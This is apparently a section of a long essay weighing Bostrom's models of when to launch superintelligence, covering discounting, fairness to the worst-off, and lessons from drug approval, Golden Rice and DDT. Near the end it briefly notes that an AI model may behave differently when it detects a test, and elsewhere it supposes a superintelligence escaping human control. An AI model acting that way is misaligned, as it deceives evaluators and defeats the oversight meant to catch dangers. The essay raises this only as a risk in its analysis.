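The tolerable risk depends heavily on how much people who are already comfortable would gain from more wealth. It also depends on how much the economy would grow without AI. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden, 2024) adds this growth to the model, which weakens the case for accepting high risks because the planner gives up less by stopping AI. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code that calculated the best pause, and the corrected results favour a pause in some cases where the original results did not.

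Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in Jones's framework rises greatly if AI also lowers mortality. A tenth car adds little to a person's life, but an extra decade gives them more time to enjoy everything else. The economic models therefore support large gambles mainly when they assume AI will lengthen lives, rather than only make people richer.

The amount of AI risk worth accepting depends heavily on whose survival counts. In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) asked when a launch would give humanity as a whole the best chance of survival. Binder's condition has almost the same form as Bostrom's, but the background danger is human extinction rather than an individual's death. If that danger is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, humanity should launch when the AI risk reaches about 1%. Bostrom's figure for the same rate of progress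 is 19%, because each person's yearly chance of dying is much higher than humanity's yearly chance of extinction. Binder concluded that leaders who care mainly about their own survival will accept more risk than humanity should.

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), is about money instead of time. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. The amount depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk, but Jones finds that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered, even with no weight on future generations. For comparison, Jones's March 2025 draft puts the cost of the American response to Covid-19 at about 4% of GDP, for a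 mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Such spending would raise Bostrom's k, the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk fell by 50% a year instead of 10%, the wait from a starting risk of 50% would shrink from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 3%. Fewer people would die during the wait or in a catastrophe. If money really can speed up safety research, people who worry about delay have as much reason to want this spending as people who worry about extinction.

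### One launch and one cure

All of Bostrom's models have a single moment of launch, after which everyone either dies or gets a much longer life. He concedes that the real process may be gradual but expects the same trade-offs to apply. Some would, but if weaker AI delivers medical advances along the way, people lose less by waiting for superintelligence. Developers could also learn from an early accident that kills few people, which they can't do if there is only one launch.

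Several readers also complained that the paper neglects other ways to extend life. Bostrom does include a case in which death rates fall sharply before the launch. The best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 in one scenario, or to about 15 at a lower discount rate. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though he told readers that technical progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far.

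The figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, as others have said, but it has little effect on the timing. If people could expect to live a million years after a successful launch, the best moment to launch would come at a risk of 19.2% instead of 18.6%. A lag between launch and cure also has little effect. If everyone waited twenty years after the launch for treatment, the risk at the best launch time would be 18.3%, because delaying the launch would still delay treatment by the same amount.

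It matters far more if some people never get the treatment. If the risk starts at 50%, someone who would gain only 20 years should want to wait almost 20 years, until the risk falls to about 6%. Someone who would gain nothing has no reason to accept any risk. Bostrom's averages assume that the benefits reach everyone, but whether they would reach the poor is in dispute.

The models also assume that a failed launch leads to death and nothing worse. Some readers feared that a few powerful people might keep control of the AI and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Including outcomes worse than death would lower the tolerable risk. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence that escaped human control might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of losing control is higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

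### Caring about more than one's own lifespan

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want things a count of life-years can't capture, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answers that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents.

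That answer covers only relationships between people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström points out that he also cares about future generations, a concern that Bostrom's analysis leaves out. He also criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence, but his doubt fits with how few people would take Bostrom's coin flip.

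Even a little concern for future generations makes the preferred wait much longer. One reader rebuilt the model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the purely self-interested choice is to wait eight months, which gives 1,120 expected years. People willing to accept 1,008 years instead could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. A fairly weak preference for humanity's survival is enough to change the date because waiting years past the self-interested optimum lowers living people's life expectancy only slightly.

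Bostrom defends the narrow focus as one part of a larger moral assessment. He adds that governments spend much more on current citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. This is true, but the 10% test doesn't require anyone to value future people as highly as themselves.

### A warning and a slogan

Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He then offers the harbour slogan as a possible practical implication and lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and use up people's willingness to pause later. It might move the work to less careful countries or into the military, or let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when development resumes. Häggström calls Bostrom's disclaimer about his person-affecting focus a "deniability clause", and Kulveit expects people to quote the paper as a general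 case for speed.

Critics of the list are right that many of its items describe pauses that fail, not pauses as such, but a government choosing a policy has to allow for failure. It should also allow for failure in Bostrom's plan, most obviously the possibility that the final pause never happens. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead, but he puts current leads at a small number of months, and the best pause in the five-year scenario lasts more than a year. In that scenario, launching without the final pause would carry a risk of about 39% if developers had taken the five years, and the full 50% if they had sprinted to superintelligence.

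## Does giving priority to the worst-off favour faster AI?

Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst-off favours faster AI. His timing models average over everyone alive, but he says the best launch date differs from person to person, and people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier one. Old and sick people may not live to see a later, safer launch. People whose lives are going badly lose less if the launch kills them and gain more if it succeeds. Giving these people's interests extra weight, as prioritarians do, makes the best date for the world as a whole earlier.

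The argument works only if the people who deserve extra weight are also the people who want haste. Often they are not.

### A pensioner and a child

By Bostrom's basic timing formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch for an average person with 40 years left is when the risk reaches 19%. He doesn't publish results for people with more or less time left. The table below comes from putting other remaining lifespans into his formula.

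| Years left without superintelligence | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | none | 6 months |
| 5 | 65% | none | 3.6 years |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3 years | 10.4 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years | 18.8 years |

A man of 80 in Lyon with heart failure and five years to live is badly off in years left, while a healthy girl of five in rural Malawi who can expect another 60 years is badly off in income. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 50%, he should want it launched at once and she should want to wait almost 13 years. Launching at once would give each of them a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting until her preferred date would cut his to 100 and raise hers to 996.

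Their interests probably differ even more, because the model's constant death rate is much too high for a child who has survived infancy. If her yearly chance of dying is one in 200 until her thirties, she should want to wait 24 years, until the risk is about 4%. The teacher's limit is also somewhat lower, because his chance of dying starts below one in five and rises as he ages.

Giving strong priority to people who will die soon could bring the best launch date much closer. Suppose that for every person with five years left there are nine with 60. If everyone's years count equally and the risk starts at 50%, the best launch date is eleven and a half years away. Counting the years of those with five left double brings it forward to ten years away, and counting them five times over brings it to three. Doubling the weight of those with 60 years left instead delays the launch by only about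 half a year, because there are so many of them that they already largely determine the date. Bostrom also worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they might keep postponing the launch.

People in poor countries are younger on average, which should make them more willing to wait. Bostrom considers this objection and answers that their remaining life expectancy is still shorter than that of people in rich countries. That appears to be wrong for Africa and Europe. Bostrom roughly estimates the world's remaining life expectancy by subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth. The same method gives about 45 years for Africa (64 minus 19) and 36 for Europe (79 minus 43). Europe's higher death rate also suggests that Europeans have fewer years left on average. If superintelligence would help everyone equally, the average African should therefore want a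 later launch than the average European. Bostrom is right about people of the same age, because a poor man of 60 can usually expect to die sooner than a rich man of 60.

### Four ways of counting years

Whether the teacher or the girl is worse off depends partly on how length of life counts. Bostrom discusses four possibilities.

If the worst-off are the people with the fewest years left, the teacher has priority and the launch should come sooner, but if they are the people who have lived the fewest years, the girl has priority and it should come later. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a single dose of a drug and two people, aged ten and twenty, who will each die at 30 without it or live to 50 with it. It seems implausible to him that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less.

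Counting total years of life avoids that problem, because both patients would otherwise die at the same age. Bostrom thinks this measure favours an earlier launch in rich countries. Young people there can expect decades of medical progress, so people who are now around 80 have the shortest total lives. He leaves the effect in poor countries open, because high infant mortality complicates it. But total lifespan differs most between countries, with gaps in life expectancy at birth that can exceed 25 years. The girl in Malawi will live to 65 and the teacher to 85, so the girl is clearly worse off on this measure, and she is the one who should want to wait.

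Measured by total years lived, the worst-off people are children who die before they are five. A launch more than five years away can't save any child now alive from dying that young, because by then each will have died or turned five. An earlier launch could save children born in the meantime, but Bostrom's calculations cover only people who already exist.

The fourth possibility is what Bostrom calls a "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is bad but living well beyond seventy is hardly better than reaching it. This implies a much later launch, because most of the 1,400 years would be worth little and priority would go to young people, who might lose the chance of a full life in a catastrophe.

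Bostrom rejects this view too. Extra years look unattractive at 85 because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, old people value their lives highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for the patients underestimated this reluctance to give up time. This is good evidence that life after seventy is worth a lot to the person living it, though someone could accept that and still think a child should come first.

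### Fair innings

In 1985 the bioethicist John Harris argued for putting the young first by comparing a life to an innings, a player's turn to bat in cricket. Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings?*, quote his argument that everyone should have an equal chance to reach some threshold age. On this view, any later years are a bonus, which society may withhold when it needs the resources to help others reach that age. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, described a widespread feeling that anyone who dies before a normal span of perhaps seventy years has been cheated, while anyone who lives longer is "living on borrowed time". He concluded that this idea of fairness requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would.

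Someone who holds this view can agree that an extra year would be wonderful for the teacher, but would say he has a weaker claim to it because he has already had his share. Bostrom observes that the fair share would grow if it became normal to live to 500, whereas on the full-cup view a life would still be complete at seventy.

Prioritarianism leads to a similar conclusion if it applies to whole lives. Suppose one dose of a drug will let either a patient of 20 live to 30 or a patient of 70 live to 80. If the value of a life is the square root of its length, the younger patient's ten years add 1.0 and the older patient's add 0.6. Adler and colleagues prove more generally that, of two people with the same incomes and survival chances at each age, a prioritarian favours the younger one when both would gain equally. This is a problem for Bostrom's argument, because it gives less weight to pensioners,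 who have the most reason to want superintelligence soon. A man of 30 who is dying of cancer would keep his priority, and he also needs superintelligence soon. But far more young people are healthy than dying, so the fair innings view on balance favours waiting.

Not everyone accepts the fair innings view. *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* reports that members of the public firmly rejected it as arbitrary and unfair when they discussed who should get scarce treatment for COVID-19. Few official guidelines for such decisions used it, and *Systemising triage* reports that public bodies in Belgium and Spain explicitly ruled it out. But *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports that people's answers to hypothetical choices fit fair innings better than rival principles.

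The philosopher Ben Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, argues that age is a poor measure of how well someone's life has gone. Someone who lives every year at 95% of full health will have had more good health by 57 than someone who lives at 60% will have had by 90. A widow of 80 in Malawi who has been ill for most of her life may have had a far worse life than a banker of 40. Davies concludes that fairness can't justify putting old people last. But it might justify putting children first, because anyone who dies in childhood is among the worst-off, however good their few years were.

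### Do the poor have less to lose?

Bostrom's claim that people with bad lives have less to lose and more to gain from a launch makes almost no difference to the result of his basic timing formula. Even if the average person's present life were worth next to nothing compared with life after a successful launch, the optimal risk at launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. This is because the prospect of another 1,400 years already outweighs a few years of ordinary life, good or bad.

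The quality of present life matters more to someone who discounts the future. When international surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, average scores range from roughly 4 in the poorest countries to about 7 in the richest. Suppose a successful launch raised everyone to 10. Suppose also that these scores measure well-being exactly, which is a strong assumption. At a discount rate of 3% and a starting risk of 50%, someone at 4 should want to wait six years and someone at 7 a little over eight. Being poor brings the preferred date forward by about two years, much less than the difference between the teacher and the girl.

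A low income also doesn't mean that a life is worth little to the person living it. Trautmann, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Value of statistical life year in extreme poverty*, surveyed about 2,900 people over 40 in rural Burkina Faso. They asked them to imagine two communities that differed only in their yearly death rate, which was five in a hundred in one and three in a hundred in the other. Some said what they would pay every year to live in the safer community, and others said what they would need to be paid to live in the more dangerous one. The researchers calculated from the answers that people valued a year of life at between 3.5 and 33.5 times the country's yearly GDP per head. The usual American figure of $10 million per life, spread over 40 remaining years, comes to roughly three times American GDP per head. Relative to income, people in one of the world's poorest places valued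 survival at least as much as Americans do.

That comparison is rough, because the questions were hypothetical and the tenfold range came only from changing how the interviewers asked about money. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, found only 26 studies of this kind across 172 low- and middle-income countries. Some economists think the relationship goes the other way. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* includes estimates for low-income countries in which the value of a life falls faster than income, so poorer people would give up a smaller share of their money for safety. That could be because they need the money for food.

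Other surveys avoid this problem by asking people how someone else should spend money. In 2018 and 2019 the research group IDinsight asked 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya to choose between programmes that save lives and programmes that hand out cash. It did the survey for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and describes it in *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power*. About 38% always chose to save children's lives, even when the alternative was cash transfers worth $10 million, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*. In a smaller follow-up in 2025, about a quarter of the Kenyan sample said that no number of cash transfers would outweigh one more child's life, according to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*.

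GiveWell cautions that respondents may have struggled with small probabilities or given the answer that sounded virtuous. They were also judging other people's lives rather than their own. Still, these surveys don't support the idea that poor people place a low value on life. This undermines the claim that the poor should accept worse odds than the rich because their present lives are worth less. It is compatible with wanting faster AI, though, because people who value survival highly may want a technology that could prolong their lives.

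### A death among the worst-off

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the losses of the worst-off as well as to their gains. If an extra year of life counts for more when it goes to a farmer in Malawi than to a banker in Paris, then a year lost to a catastrophe also counts for more when the farmer loses it.

Adler and colleagues calculated how a person's income affects the value of saving their life. Giving priority to the worst-off strengthens a poor person's claim, but a poor person gains less well-being from survival because they have less to spend in the extra years. In a simulation based on American incomes and survival rates, these two effects cancelled out under a moderate degree of priority, so saving a life was worth the same at every income. In some of their prioritarian calculations, a poor person's life counted for more. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, the value of saving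 a life rose steeply with income.

Prioritarians also disagree about how to treat risk. Ex ante prioritarianism applies the extra weight to each person's expected well-being, while ex post prioritarianism applies it to each person's well-being in each possible outcome. Bostrom's argument fits the ex ante form, since he works out which gamble would be best for each person and then asks whose interests should count most.

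The ex post form makes the gamble itself less attractive for a child, because a life that ends at five is one of the worst possible outcomes. Suppose the girl in Malawi will live for exactly another 60 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it. If every year of life counts equally, launching now is better for her than never launching as long as the risk is below 96%. If the value of her life is the square root of its length, the limit is 83%, and if it is the logarithm, the limit is 55%. For the teacher, the limit is at least 98% in all three cases.

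Ex post weighting hardly changes the launch date that is best for the girl, because dying at eight is equally bad whether malaria or AI causes it. But it does make her interests count for more than the teacher's, about twice as much with logarithmic weighting. In the imaginary population with nine young people for each old one, that would delay the launch by about half a year, so giving priority to the worst-off would slightly favour slower AI.

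Both forms of prioritarianism have problems. The ex post form can reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects. The ex ante form can prefer one policy to another that is at least as likely to achieve any given level of overall value.

### Having enough

Sufficientarians disagree about gambling with the lives of people who have too little. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* interprets fair innings as a sufficientarian idea whose threshold is measured in years of life or in the opportunity for a good life.

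If the threshold is seventy years, the girl in Malawi will fall five years short of it. A sufficientarian who wants as many people as possible to reach seventy would accept any risk of catastrophe below 100% on her behalf, because only superintelligence can get her there. One who wants to reduce the number of years people fall short would accept a risk only below about 8%, because a catastrophe would leave her 65 years short instead of five. For a man of 30 with a year to live, the same person would accept a risk of up to 97.5%.

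The more plausible version counts the years by which people fall short of seventy. Davies points out that if we counted only how many people reach seventy, we would have to give one more year to a person of 69 rather than 49 more to a person of 20. On either version, the teacher's remaining years hardly matter because he is already past seventy. A sufficientarian might add an income threshold, which would strengthen the girl's interest in superintelligence if superintelligence would really lift her out of poverty.

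### Comparing complaints one by one

Contractualists object to adding up years across a population. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, a rule for how to act is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. The test is to compare individuals' complaints one against another, so small benefits to a billion people can't outweigh a grave complaint from one person.

This favours the teacher at first, because he would lose 600 expected years by waiting until the girl's preferred date, while she would lose about 300 if the launch happened on his. His complaint is therefore larger, and it doesn't matter that there are nine people in her position for each one in his. But contractualists can also consider how badly off each person would end up. He would die at 85, while she might die at five because other people chose to risk her life. Many people think that killing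 someone is worse than failing to save them. If that is right, her complaint may well be stronger, even though she would lose fewer expected years.

The strongest complaint against an early launch would come from a third person, a villager whom the treatment would never reach. He would face the same risk of dying in a catastrophe as everyone else but gain no extra years of life. As a safeguard, Häggström proposes requiring the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but the villager could still be outvoted. A contractualist would have to justify the risk to him, and could not do so by pointing out that other people will live for 1,400 years.

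## What do drug approval, genetically modified crops and DDT show about deaths from delay?

People argued about deaths from delay long before AI, mostly over medicines. A regulator can approve a new drug that is harmful or useless, or delay or refuse a good one. Both mistakes can kill. The economist Alex Tabarrok says the victims of delay lie in an "invisible graveyard". In Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), he argues that failing to see it biases decisions in favour of delay.

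When an approved drug injures people, the victims can be identified and there are lawsuits and hearings, but when a good drug comes late, patients die of their disease and their families rarely learn that a remedy was awaiting approval. According to The Patriot Post (2011), Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said in 1974 that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* mentions an exception, the well-organised AIDS patients who publicly attacked the agency for withholding drugs. As the blogger Scott Alexander argues in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA*, officials are doing their best in a job where people punish them for approving a harmful drug but not for delaying a good one.

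The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks how many people died waiting for the FDA to approve a drug that will now start saving lives. It's a good question, but the answer depends partly on whether anyone had good evidence before the approval that the drug worked.

### Thalidomide, beta-blockers and Vioxx

Thalidomide, a sedative that a German company began selling in 1957, caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. It never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a new drug works, in addition to proving that it is safe.

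In an article quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson call this law a second and worse tragedy, because it led companies to develop fewer good drugs. They are right that it would have done little to prevent the first tragedy, since the older safety rule had already kept thalidomide off the American market.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic estimate of the law's cost in 1973. He calculated that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug spending. He thought the law had prevented little waste, because drugs that didn't work had lost sales quickly anyway.

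Critics had two good objections. First, new drugs were also becoming scarcer in countries without such a law. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States, but about threefold in Britain. Second, sales are a poor guide to whether a drug works. When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products it had approved before 1962 on safety alone, it found about 1,000 of them ineffective.

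There is better evidence that slow reviews cause deaths. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to new drugs saved at least 140,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

Individual cases are harder to assess. Beta-blockers are heart drugs that reduce the risk of dying after a heart attack. According to the Daily Signal, the FDA stopped approving them because they caused cancer in animals, then said in 1981 that a newly approved one might save 17,000 lives a year. The Daily Signal concludes that the delay may have killed 100,000 people. To reach that figure, every suitable patient would have had to miss out on the drug for about six years because of the delay. But an older beta-blocker had been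 on sale in America for other conditions since the 1960s, so doctors could already prescribe it, and the most convincing trial results in heart attack patients came only in 1981. Many suitable patients still weren't getting beta-blockers well into the 1990s. Practolol, a beta-blocker that had looked promising in a British-led trial, damaged some patients' eyes and intestines, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The delay probably killed people, but far fewer than 100,000.

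Vioxx, a painkiller the FDA approved in 1999, is the opposite case. A year later, a trial found more heart attacks among patients taking it than among those taking an older painkiller. Merck, the manufacturer, suggested that this was because the older drug protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

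Hardly any of those patients could have known that Vioxx was responsible, because heart attacks are common at the ages when people take painkillers. So deaths from approving a bad drug can go unnoticed, just as deaths from delay can. Doctors did trace the harm from thalidomide, because babies are so rarely born without limbs.

### How much proof is enough?

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates which standard of proof would do the least expected harm, counting harm from both approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. The usual standard allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. For pancreatic cancer, a terminal illness without existing therapies, the working-paper version put the best chance to allow at 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5%, so the usual standard is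 too lax by this measure.

Suppose companies test 1,000 cancer drugs, half of which work. If the trials detect 80% of working drugs under a standard that approves 2.5% of useless ones, the regulator refuses 100 good drugs and approves 12 or 13 useless ones. With the same trials and a looser standard that approves 27.9% of useless drugs, the regulator refuses only about 7 good drugs but approves about 140 useless ones. The looser standard is better if approving a useless drug does less than about three-quarters of the harm of refusing a good one. That is likely when patients will soon die anyway, but much less likely when they could suffer side effects for decades. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017), Lo adds that looser standards for the deadliest diseases would also encourage companies to develop more treatments.

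### Faster trials in the pandemic

Scientists designed the first COVID-19 vaccines within weeks of learning the virus's genetic sequence, but most people could not get one until 2021. The process was fast by normal standards. It took ten months, according to Healthcare Economist, when predictions had ranged from 12 to 18. Even so, the economist Casey Mulligan estimated that a six-month delay cost the United States about a trillion dollars, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Mulligan points out that people who can't get a vaccine turn to substitutes that nobody has to prove safe, such as closing schools or skipping medical appointments.

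Some scientists and ethicists proposed deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which could have shown within weeks whether a Covid-19 vaccine worked. Thousands offered to take part. Opponents objected that doctors had no reliable treatment if a volunteer became very ill, and that tests on healthy young adults would reveal little about older people. British researchers infected volunteers in 2021 without serious harm, but by then several vaccines were in use. It is unclear how much time such trials would have saved, because preparing the virus took months and the main conventional trials gave results less than four months after they began.

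In August 2021 American paediatricians urged the FDA to authorise the Covid vaccine for young children on the basis of a smaller trial, but the agency wanted more data on rare side effects. Tabarrok, quoted in *The Death Toll of Delay* (2021), could not recall a major medical organisation ever making such a request. The Villanovan's *The FDA's Invisible Graveyard During the Pandemic* counts 48 days between the end of a successful trial of the antiviral drug Paxlovid and its authorisation. The drug could have saved some of the people who died in those weeks. But Pfizer took the first 11 of those days to apply, and it expected to have only about 180,000 courses ready worldwide by the end of the year, so most patients would have gone without the drug even if the FDA had authorised it sooner.

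Moving too fast can hurt poor children too. In 2016 the Philippine government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine, and more than 800,000 received it. In late 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi, disclosed that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in children who had not had the disease before vaccination. The share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018, and a measles outbreak killed hundreds of people in 2019. So approving one product too early can also delay the use of others that work.

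### Golden Rice

The people waiting for Golden Rice were clearly among the world's poorest. Swiss and German scientists created the rice in 1999 by adding genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds children and makes common infections more dangerous.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life to the delay of Golden Rice in the decade from 2002. The figure includes time spent in illness as well as early deaths, and it discounts later years by 3% a year. Without discounting, it is about 2 million. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it uses the pessimistic scenario from earlier research, in which the rice would remove only about 9% of the harm that vitamin A deficiency does in India.

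The 2002 starting date is not cautious, because nobody had a usable variety then. The first Golden Rice contained very little beta-carotene, and scientists did not report a much richer version until 2005. Breeders then spent years crossing the new genes into local varieties. The version they first chose gave disappointing yields in Philippine field trials, so the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) had to switch to another. Regulators did not cause these biological problems.

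Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready by 2002, and that regulation had made the technical problems worse. Because regulators assess each genetic insertion separately, developing several versions in parallel was very expensive, so breeders worked on one at a time. This reasonably explains why one bad choice caused such a long delay, but not why the first rice was so weak. Without a usable variety in 2002, the estimate of 1.4 million is not credible.

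Since about 2017, regulators and courts have been a far bigger obstacle. According to IRRI, the application in Bangladesh was submitted in November and December 2017. In 2018, food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States found the rice safe to eat, according to The Business Standard's *Despite opposition, GMO may be the way forward*. Bangladesh had still not approved it in 2024, when Banglanews24 reported that ministries were asking for comments from agencies with no role in the decision.

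The Philippines permitted commercial planting in July 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about environmental effects. In December 2025 the ban was still in force while the Supreme Court reviewed it. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) mentions Supreme Court rulings that exposed flaws in the biosafety rules, but doesn't say whether the court has decided the appeal.

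No new crop could meet a standard of full certainty, and the standard leaves out the children who go without the crop. Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reports that the order also covered field testing. That makes it harder to gather the evidence the judges wanted.

Philippine regulators do approve other modified crops. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that in April they allowed planting of a rice enriched with iron and zinc. MASIPAG, a farmers' network that took part in the case against Golden Rice, opposes this rice too, arguing that malnutrition comes from poverty and falling real wages. That may be right, but children who lack iron now need it before wages rise. As for Golden Rice, many children already get vitamin A from cheap capsules, and vitamin A deficiency has become less common in the Philippines and Bangladesh,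 according to the Institute of Agricultural Sciences for Southern Vietnam's *Quarter Century of Golden Rice* (2025). Each year without Golden Rice therefore probably leads to fewer deaths now than it would have twenty years ago.

### DDT

Some opponents of environmental regulation claim that a ban on the insecticide DDT led to millions of deaths from malaria. They often blame Rachel Carson, whose 1962 book *Silent Spring* described how pesticides harmed wildlife.

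The American ban on DDT came too late to explain why the worldwide campaign to eradicate malaria failed. The World Health Organization began the campaign in 1955, relying mainly on spraying DDT inside houses, and gave up on early worldwide eradication in 1969. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. The ban did not apply to other countries, and American factories went on exporting the chemical. The campaign had never covered most of sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria killed the most people.

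Mosquitoes had begun to develop resistance to DDT by the early 1950s. Farmers' heavy spraying of crops made this worse, so restrictions on farm use may have kept DDT effective against malaria for longer. India never stopped using DDT against malaria, yet its recorded cases rose from about 100,000 a year in the mid-1960s to more than six million in 1976. In Sri Lanka, recorded cases fell from nearly three million in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The government then stopped spraying because malaria seemed beaten, and an epidemic followed a few years later. The country went back to DDT but replaced it in the 1970s because of resistance. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts DDT worldwide, still allows countries to use it against malaria.

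Giving up DDT did do some harm. South Africa replaced it in 1996 with insecticides that one of the main malaria mosquitoes could resist, and by 2000 the country had more than 60,000 malaria cases a year. Cases fell sharply after it brought back DDT and introduced a better drug. Some aid donors were also reluctant to pay for DDT, which may have led to deaths elsewhere. But this harm falls far short of millions of deaths. Deaths from delay are easy to overlook, but they are also easy to exaggerate because there is no register to check an estimate against.

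### How far the comparison with AI holds

The worst mistakes in drug approval have done limited harm, and regulators or companies could stop it by withdrawing the drug. Vioxx did no further harm once patients had stopped taking it and its effects had worn off, but nobody could withdraw an AI that had killed most of humanity.

This difference matters even if AI would save an enormous number of lives. During a 126-day delay, 21.7 million people would die, or 0.26% of those alive. Even if superintelligence could have saved them all, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.26 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.026 points would be enough. But if the delay didn't lower the risk at all, the deaths it caused would have no offsetting benefit.

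Wesseler and Zilberman include a similar condition in their model of Golden Rice. When a decision might do permanent harm, a government should give the feared harm extra weight if waiting will show whether the fear is justified. They multiply the harm by:

(μ + h) / (μ + (1 − q) · h)

Here μ is the discount rate, h is the yearly rate at which an answer is likely to arrive, and q is the chance that the fear proves groundless. With their figures of about 3%, 10% and 50%, each dollar of feared harm counts as $1.63. If the answer were likely to come within about a year instead of ten, each dollar would count as $1.94. If no answer would ever come, waiting to learn more would be pointless, and each dollar would count as $1. Someone who thinks the delay of Golden Rice was a disgrace can therefore use the same reasoning to support a slowdown in AI, if the possible harm is great and safety research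 is making progress.

The work of Isakov and colleagues doesn't clearly support either slowing AI or speeding it up. Approving a dangerous AI could be immeasurably worse than approving a useless cancer drug, which is a reason for a much stricter standard. But Bostrom in effect treats everyone as terminally ill, and if a good AI would give people another 1,400 years of life, refusing it would also be a terrible mistake.

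Someone with pancreatic cancer who takes an unproven drug mainly risks their own life, but an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never used AI. DDT is a closer parallel, because farmers who sprayed it on cotton helped breed DDT-resistant mosquitoes that infected other people's children with malaria.

AI is also harder to test than drugs. Drug trials are informative because the patients in them resemble later patients, and because a pill works the same way whether or not it is being tested. Even so, trials can miss rare or slow effects. An AI model may behave differently if it detects a test, and a trial with a few thousand users can't show what a much more capable system would do if it controlled factories or weapons. Developers do have some advantages over drug companies, since they can run a model through millions of situations and study its internal workings, and weaker models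 may reveal dangers before stronger ones arrive.

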